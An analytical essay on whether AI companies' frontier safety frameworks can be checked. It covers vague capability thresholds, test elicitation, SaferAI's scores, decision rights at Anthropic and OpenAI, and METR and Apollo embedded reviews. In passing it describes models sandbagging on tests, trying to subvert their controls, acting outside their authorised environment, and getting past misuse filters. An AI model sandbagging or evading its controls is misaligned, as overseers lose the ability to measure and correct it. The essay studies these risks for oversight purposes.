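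Over a century, a yearly risk of 1% gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, and a yearly risk of 0.01% gives a 1% chance. But it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1. Even that assumes the risk stays constant, while companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones. A catastrophe within the first three years would be much stronger evidence, since it is 99 times as likely at the higher risk, but people want to know which risk they face before one happens.

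NASA made this mistake with the space shuttle. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Officials often argued that a risk was acceptable because earlier flights had survived it. Challenger broke up on the programme's twenty-fifth flight. If the engineers' figure was right, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely, so those safe returns could not show that management's figure was right.

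### Evidence short of a catastrophe

Feynman's answer was to look at smaller failures. If the risk was as high as the engineers thought, flights should have had trouble and near misses long before a disaster, and they did. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets. The designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the erosion that had made a ring fail in an experiment, and officials said this gave them "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, which means the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

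Engineers can also use smaller failures to estimate risk roughly. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, which suggested a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, compared with management's figure of 1 in 100,000.

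People can also protect a claim against this kind of evidence by changing what counts as a failure. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's engines, NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and Feynman remarked that "with this definition no engine has yet failed". He accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights, but doubted that anyone knew this. Warning signs are much more useful if people decide beforehand what will count as one.

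For an AI company, such signs might include dangerous requests that get past a filter, or abilities that its tests missed and users later found. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, describes Anthropic's first framework as a way of measuring catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe. The company infers this risk from indicators such as test scores and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Kasirzadeh asks whether the resulting safety levels track the real risk, and whether different evaluators would assign the same level.

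Outsiders could test some of these indicators quickly. Suppose a company claims that its filter lets through fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the filter would have about a 5% chance of blocking 3,000 independent requests in a row. So a few days of testing could support the company's claim as strongly as three centuries without a catastrophe would support a claim that the yearly risk is below 1%. But real attackers don't send requests at random, and Kasirzadeh points out that red-teaming depends on the testers' skill and cannot cover every possible input. Someone would also still have to argue what the filter's performance implies about the overall risk.

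### Keeping every promise when the risk is too high

The company in the invented example could obey its rule and still be dangerous. Its threshold concerns novices, so it could release a model without safeguards if the model helped only experts make a new pathogen. Its tests could also miss an ability the model has. Many commitments apply only if the company *finds* that a model has crossed the threshold, so releasing a model after a test that missed the ability would not breach them. Kasirzadeh adds that several models, each below the threshold, could together enable a catastrophe that none of them could cause alone.

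In cases like these the framework is inadequate, but nobody has breached it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes reviews of whether a company follows its framework from reviews of whether the framework is good enough. A reviewer with full access to a company's records might find no breach and still not know whether the risk was acceptable.

Current frameworks give reviewers little basis for judging whether they are adequate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, companies scored below 25% on defining verifiable risk tolerances and near zero on identifying previously unknown risks. If a company never says how much risk is acceptable, even a precise estimate of the risk cannot show that the company has accepted too much.

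Campbell proposed a way for governments to admit that a policy was inadequate. If officials present a reform as certain to work, finding out that it has failed becomes too risky for them. He suggested they instead commit to solving the problem, and say in advance that they would try Policy A for five years and move to Policy B if there was no significant improvement. An AI company could similarly name the warning signs that would make it replace its safeguards, and promise to act on them. If those signs appeared, they would be evidence that the framework was inadequate, and the company would break its promise if it ignored them.

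## Thresholds that are vague or cannot be measured

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company has to define the threshold's terms, choose tests, get the model's best performance on them, and interpret the results. Someone can explain away an unwelcome result at any of these stages, often without saying anything false.

Suppose a company's threshold is the ability to "significantly help" novices make a biological weapon. In its uplift trial, novices complete 25% of a harmless laboratory task without the model and 40% with it. Someone who wants to release the model could argue that 15 percentage points is not significant, or that the task is much easier than making a real pathogen. If the gap had been 2 points, the same person could have accepted the result without asking whether the novices knew how to use the model well. Any of these arguments might be right, but nobody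 said before the trial which result would mean that the model had crossed the threshold.

### What the words leave open

The table compares five thresholds from four companies. The Google DeepMind and Meta wording comes from their 2025 frameworks, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic's wording is from July 2026. The cyber threshold is the one OpenAI applied to its Astra model in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

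| Company | Danger | What the model can do | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known biological and chemical weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | How much help is significant |
| OpenAI (High) | Known biological and chemical threats | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | How much help is meaningful |
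| Google DeepMind | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Give "uplift in reference scenarios" | How much uplift |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Cyberattacks | Find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | How many systems, and how well defended |
| Meta | Cyberattacks | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help | How cheaply or quickly |

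The biological thresholds all depend on how much a model helps, but none of them specifies the amount. The cyber thresholds describe a completed task, which is easier to recognise. If a model broke into a fully patched corporate network by itself, Meta could hardly deny that it had happened. It could still argue about the cost, because its scenario requires the attack to cost "significantly less" than the same service on the black market, or to take a short time.

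Even a clear threshold can be set in the wrong place. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's High cyber threshold vague and its Critical one extremely high. The High threshold requires a model to automate hacking work, and the post raises the concern that models could make human hackers far more effective before they automate any of it. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, so a model cannot cross any threshold in the table through hacking ability alone.

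Companies also differ in how they describe the harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI's figures are much lower, at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". The OpenAI and xAI definitions specify how bad the harm would be but not how likely it must be. Either company could accept a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of that harm without contradicting its definition.

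Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons shows how a company can narrow vague wording. A model reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In footnotes, Anthropic explains that there are perhaps hundreds of such experts worldwide, that the team using the model has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to what the team could have done with the best AI models of 2023. These details leave much less room for disagreement about whether a model meets the threshold, though people could still disagree.

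Some dangers have no threshold because nobody knows how to measure them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant to risk only if it meets five criteria, including that it is measurable. OpenAI puts dangers it understands less well into separate research categories. Anthropic's March 2025 policy similarly left out highly persuasive models, saying the company did not yet understand persuasion well enough. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that failing to understand a danger is no reason to think it is small. They think Anthropic could justify the omission only by arguing that the risk from persuasion was below some stated probability.

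### From a threshold to a test

A common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

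This is fast progress, but it doesn't show how close the models were to OpenAI's High threshold, which isn't defined as a score on this exercise. A sceptic could also play down the 76% because the organisers planted the flaws and nobody was defending the system. Meta connects the test to its threshold more closely. It lists reliably completing complex capture-the-flag challenges, "at the level of a professional cyber expert", among the abilities that would enable the corporate break-in it describes. A company could test that fairly directly once it had decided which challenges count as complex and what success rate counts as reliable.

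Risks from biology are harder to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it did not think these tests were enough to show that the risk was high, because knowing the answers is different from doing the work. It had also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish, so a company can dismiss a realistic study as out of date, whatever its results.

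Anthropic's first policy relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced this requirement with one that its staff make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. These reasons are good, and the new rule also puts the burden of argument on the company, but a company that names no tests in advance can decide which results matter after seeing them.

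### Getting the model to do its best

A model's score depends partly on how hard testers work to draw out its abilities, which researchers call elicitation. Testers can ask the model to reason step by step, give it tools, or let it make many attempts and keep the best. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only show that the testers used poor methods. Collman and colleagues therefore describe test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and criticise companies for treating them as an upper bound. A capable model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

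A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a company thinks a new model is equally likely to be above or below a threshold. Its tests catch 70% of the models that are above and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the probability that the model is above the threshold is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.23.

If the tests find no dangerous ability, there is still a 23% chance that the model has it. To bring that chance below 5%, the tests would have to detect about 95% of the models above the threshold. The company can't easily measure that detection rate, because it would need models whose true abilities it already knew.

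In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its own tests had left out basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have underestimated the models' abilities by much. Its policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that testers would notice a dangerous ability before further scaling produced it. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish this buffer because it had no technique that could predict one with confidence.

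Anthropic then replaced the sixfold buffer, and a rule about using 1% of computing power for elicitation, with more general requirements. Testers now had to match the effort of a realistic attacker and estimate informally how further progress would change the results. Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluations was too immature for anyone to say how large the buffer should be. That may well be true, but the company had been able to see from the number that it had fallen short. It is much harder to show that testers made less effort than a realistic attacker would.

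### The judgement on Claude Opus 4.6

Someone has to weigh the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, based on assessments it called "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, the policy then in force would have required the company to set out the main risks of the model pursuing aims of its own and to explain how it had reduced them.

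When Anthropic launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable. It therefore published one for Opus 4.6, even though it had found that the threshold did not require one.

Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering that its grounds for the finding were getting weaker, but it did not say in the announcement what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic also stood to gain from the finding, and an outsider who read the announcement could not tell whether a disinterested expert would have agreed.

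Two weeks later, Anthropic published a new version of its policy and said that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It had hoped that models would cross the thresholds clearly, so that it could use those events to persuade other companies and governments to act. But when models approached the thresholds, its own staff could not tell whether the models had passed them. Anthropic concluded that this uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to act.

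### When a company cannot rule a danger out

In these unclear cases, Anthropic says it has put the safeguards in place anyway as a precaution. OpenAI has done something similar for hacking. Axios reported that by December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold.

Requiring a company to act unless it can show that a model is below a threshold gives it a reason to write clearer thresholds and develop better tests. Suppose that some models are clearly below the threshold, some are clearly above it, and the rest are disputed. If the company has to act only when a model is clearly above, it can release every disputed model without extra protection, and vaguer wording increases the number of disputed models. If it has to show that a model is below to avoid acting, it must protect every disputed model, so vague wording costs it money.

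Uncertainty about whether a model has reached a threshold can place a considerable burden on its developer. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused some of its work on the model, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and tests.

Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some of the tighter precautions were also a response to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By the time OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, it had been taking precautions for more than three weeks because the model might meet it. OpenAI released the model two days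 after the confirmation with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

Outsiders can also check whether a company that adopts this rule has followed it. If the company announces that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability and then releases the model without the matching safeguards, it has broken the rule. Inconclusive evidence is not an excuse, because the rule is meant for cases where the evidence is inconclusive.

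Companies don't always write the rule down, though. OpenAI's release rule refers to models that "reach a High capability threshold", so acting on a mere possibility goes further than the wording requires. A company can still decide that it has ruled the danger out, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. No test can reduce the chance to zero, so somebody has to decide how small a chance is small enough. In the calculation above, a company could have ruled the danger out if it accepted a 25% chance, but not if it insisted on 5%.

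### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measured how much the companies had specified. Lily Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each of twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its decisions.

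A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and 100% if the framework covered it in exemplary detail. Commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two more checked it for consistency, and the team published the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best answer to each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%.

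Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company combined a severity of harm with a probability. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on giving numerical capability thresholds. None scored above 10% on numerical standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time.

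The study has important limits, most of which SaferAI acknowledges. It scored documents, so a careful company could score lower than a careless one that publishes more. It also checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good, so a company could earn a high mark for a precise threshold that it had set far too high. Scoring also involved judgement, since the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is vague.

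Other evaluators have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, but SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third, and it scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

The overall scores are therefore a poor guide to which company is safest. Some of the individual findings are much firmer. When the finding is that a framework gives no probability of severe harm, for example, anyone can check it by reading the framework.

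### The demand for numbers

Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, had earlier proposed with other colleagues that companies start from a numerical risk tolerance. SaferAI's example is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. The company then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards. It has to explain why meeting the standard once the sign appears would keep the risk within the tolerance. Publishing the tolerance would also make it obvious if the company later decided to accept more risk.

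Collman and colleagues, speaking only for themselves in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), read five frameworks from 2023 to early 2025. None stated an acceptable level of residual risk or provided for estimating probabilities. They similarly want companies to put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and update it as they learn more. They answer the objection that people would just say the numbers were wrong by saying that inviting such criticism is largely the purpose.

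Because NASA management gave its estimate of the space shuttle's risk as a number, Feynman could show that it was badly wrong. He could not have done the same with an assurance that NASA had "sufficiently minimised" the risk.

The companies reply that nobody yet knows how to produce such numbers reliably. The SaferAI results partly support this. Even the imaginary company with all the best answers scored only 39% on analysing risk, compared with 75% on governance. Stelling and her colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

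This is a good reply to the demand for accurate estimates, but a weaker one to the demand for a tolerance. A tolerance is a decision about how much risk to accept, and a company can make that decision before it has the evidence to estimate the risk. The company might object that a tolerance is useless without a reliable estimate to compare it with, since staff could always produce a guess just below the limit. They could, but they would have to publish the guess, and other people could then ask how they arrived at it.

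### Which vagueness was avoidable

Some of the vagueness comes from gaps in knowledge that clearer wording would not fill. Nobody knows exactly how well a harmless laboratory task predicts whether a novice could make a pathogen, and it would be unethical to find out by letting novices try. Testers also can't know what a model will be able to do with tools that others have yet to build.

Companies could have avoided much of the remaining vagueness, since some of them already have. OpenAI and xAI give figures for severe harm. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI also has a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it by helping to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a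 factor of two, and Google DeepMind's included a "2x" figure until the company removed it in 2025.

A company could define "significantly help" in the same way, for example as doubling the success rate of novices in a specified trial. The choice of two would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, and we can still tell when a driver has broken it. The company could also list the elicitation techniques its testers must use, which would make omissions like those Anthropic found in 2024 easy to spot.

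Before a company tests a new model, it could publish the result that would make it treat that model as having crossed the threshold. Fixed numbers go out of date. A hacking score that looked alarming in August 2025 would have looked ordinary by November. But the company could set a new figure for each model, so no figure would need to last for years.

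## Who has the final say, and who can check

Even if a company announces in advance which test result would mean that a model had crossed a threshold, somebody has to decide whether the tests were good enough, whether the safeguards will work and whether to release the model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the leaders of the company that wants to sell the model make these decisions, and outsiders see only part of the evidence, so they mostly have to trust the company. If a company published all its evidence, outside experts could check its reasoning and object, even though it still made the decision itself. An independent decision-maker would at least have nothing to gain from a release, even if the evidence stayed secret.

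### How a decision reaches the top

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's own experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. Anthropic does not specify what happens if the two disagree.

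After approving the report, they must promptly send it, with their decision and the internal feedback, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. Neither votes at this stage, and the policy doesn't expressly let either reverse the decision, although a board can always instruct or replace a chief executive. The board and the trust must both approve the report, however, if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

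Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports that somebody has broken it. These roles might conflict. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting staff report to someone else, anonymously if they wish. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept residual risk. The board can reverse that decision.

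Leadership's power to accept residual risk could be narrow or broad. On the narrow reading, leaders may accept only the risk that remains once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger, as the release rule requires. Because they also have the last word on what is sufficient, they could break the rule only by releasing a model whose safeguards they themselves thought insufficient. On the broad reading, they may accept a larger risk, even if the Advisory Group has found the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's rule then resembles the invented rule with an override, which leaders could never break.

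### What "will", "may" and "as appropriate" commit a company to

SaferAI gave companies lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". The table uses commitments from Anthropic's current policy to show why this difference matters.

| Wording | Commitment | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| "Will" | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Going more than six months without one |
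| "Will aim to" | Minimise redactions | Making no real effort to limit them |
| "Will ... or" | Keep to the safeguards described in a Risk Report, or track and report changes | Departing from them and not reporting it |
| "As appropriate" | Include tests by outside parties | Leaving them out while believing they were appropriate |
| "May" | Tell the public about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk | Nothing |

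The last row matters most to outsiders. If staff report a breach, and Anthropic confirms both the breach and a material risk to safety, it must promptly notify the board, but the policy doesn't require it to tell anyone else. The public could therefore go on believing that Anthropic had kept its policy after the company had confirmed a breach.

A commitment to act "as appropriate" is a little easier to breach, because the company has to judge honestly what is appropriate, like the employer in Williston's treatise who must pay what he considers right and proper. But whether the company judged honestly depends on what somebody believed, and outsiders can discover that only from an email, a memo or a witness.

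A commitment that uses the word "will" can still be weak if the duty begins only when the company reaches a conclusion. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of *determining* that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed. If staff suspect this in March but the company doesn't reach a conclusion until June, the 30 days start in June. A deadline that ran from the model's first internal use would be much easier to check.

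### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

Anthropic says it will work towards having outside organisations review its Risk Reports and publish comments on them. It must obtain such a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted".

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic revised its definition of that threshold in April and July 2026, and both times it also changed when a review is required. METR and Anthropic have also disagreed about the early warning threshold for automated research.

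A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each make this finding, so managers cannot block it by disagreeing. Employees who see the full text can also object if they think the public version is misleading. In July, Anthropic narrowed access to the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, saying that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

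The trust's powers make the narrow rule less of a problem. Since April 29, 2026, it has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report or part of one, whether or not the two conditions hold. It must also approve the reviewers. But a review it requests can be private, so the public may learn nothing from it.

When a full review does take place, the terms are fairly strong. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and trust receiving it, and Anthropic may remove only what the law requires or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days on the report's reasoning, its level of risk and whether the redactions were reasonable. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Neither the reviewing organisation nor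 the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers may not have family, romantic or household ties to Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic's yearly outside review of its conduct covers only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that experts drafted a report, the right people approved it and the board received it on time, and the report could pass even if it greatly underestimated the risk. Anthropic also doesn't promise to publish the reviewer's conclusions.

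### What METR found in the Risk Reports

METR's first findings show that such reviews can catch errors. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

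In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The terms were weaker than those of a full review under Anthropic's policy. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

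A company's veto over the publication of reviews can affect what readers learn even if the company never uses it. The veto does not make published criticism less credible, but if no critical review appears, readers cannot tell whether the reviewers were satisfied or the company stopped them from publishing. Reviewers who know about the veto may also soften a draft before the company sees it.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

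In its August report, Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed anyway. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mostly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason will weaken as models improve, so METR's verdict on the July models does not carry over to later ones.

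Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This criticism is more basic than a disagreement about the result. If an assessment would probably have reached the same conclusion whether the risk was high or low, that conclusion is poor evidence that the risk is low.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this without printing the examples, so a reviewer can correct a misleading public record even when the details have to stay secret.

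Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the section. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review took 24 minutes and began with an acknowledgement of a conflict of interest. Claude wrote that the section was largely faithful but, in one place, "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment when a more abstract description was possible. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. Claude's review cannot replace an independent one, because Anthropic built the model and was assessing it, but it did identify a redaction that outsiders could ask about.

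### Evaluators inside the companies

A reviewer who works only from a company's report sees only what the company chose to include. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that directly testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's monitoring or how it responds when a model behaves badly. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

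Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind on October 15, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. METR can disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) soon disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

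OpenAI followed a month later, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works on an agreed subject and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The agreements are more limited than Anthropic's with METR. Transluce's staff, for example, spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

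Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. They will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can bring them out, whether they happen when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what conditions it worked under.

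That right was useful within weeks. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the project. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. If Apollo reports no subversion in the end, readers will know that it may not have been able to find any.

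On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded from the agreements that OpenAI had not met that promise. He thought it plausible that OpenAI had met a weaker promise it made under the White House Accord, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Critics could check the agreements against Altman's promise because he had specified the level of access.

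The projects also differ in purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that evaluators inside companies should check whether those companies keep their safety commitments. An evaluator with that job and an employee's access could see breaches that no outsider would. OpenAI says its assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors might notice a breach of the Preparedness Framework, but looking for one is not their stated task.

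Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR's arrangement is not much of a check, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to leave it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people being audited would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

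Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, which include the right to publish without a veto. That right answers part of the objection, and METR's criticisms so far do not read like those of a captive reviewer. But the point about authority still holds, because Anthropic could end METR's access. Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and a bank cannot simply ask those supervisors to leave. Ending METR's access would publicly embarrass Anthropic, but that risk protects the access less than a legal duty would.

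### The case for discretion and secrecy

The companies' best argument for discretion is that evidence about a new model is never complete. A rule that forbade any release while experts still disagreed would block nearly every release. An outside body would also have to use judgement, because it would be weighing the same ambiguous test results. Company staff also know the model best and can act fastest if it turns out to be dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei has similarly defended the changes to Anthropic's policy by arguing that the company needs flexibility.

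There are also good reasons for some secrecy. A company that published every prompt that had got past its filters would be giving attackers instructions. Anthropic adds in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Publishing them could also help competitors build more capable models, which someone worried about the pace of AI development might consider a danger in itself. Anthropic is also right that outside review has few precedents in this field, and it calls its own approach an experiment.

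These arguments support keeping some details from the public, but they are much less convincing as reasons to keep them from a vetted reviewer who has promised confidentiality. Anthropic itself uses reviewers to make up for what it withholds from the public. The arguments also don't justify withholding everything about an incident. In a September letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not released logs of several cybersecurity incidents (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The company had also not answered how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment. Logs might contain information that would help an attacker, but a single number would be almost no help. Anthropic may not have had a reliable count, however.

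### Whether a wrong decision would leave a trace

Someone must have the final say, so it matters whether anyone could later show that this person was wrong. That requires a record, made at the time of the decision, that contains a claim later evidence could contradict and that someone independent can read.

Anthropic's "ultimate determination" is fairly easy to check. When the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, they leave a record of its evidence, its conclusions and an explanation of why the benefits justify the risks. The board and trust also receive the internal feedback, so they can see whether staff objected. Because Anthropic divided its argument about misalignment into numbered claims, METR could accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. If somebody later found that the July models had strong covert capabilities, the record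 would show that Anthropic had called this unlikely. It would be harder to show that Anthropic was wrong to call a safeguard "somewhat likely" to work, because that wording allows for many failures.

However, the record would show a mistake rather than a breach, because the policy sets no level of risk above which the two executives must refuse approval. They could approve a report that described the risk as high, as long as they explained why the benefits justified it and obtained the extra approval if they relied on comparisons with competitors.

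If Anthropic began using a relevant model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how Anthropic made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable in light of new information. Anthropic assesses its own decision, but it must do so publicly, and a reviewer can disagree.

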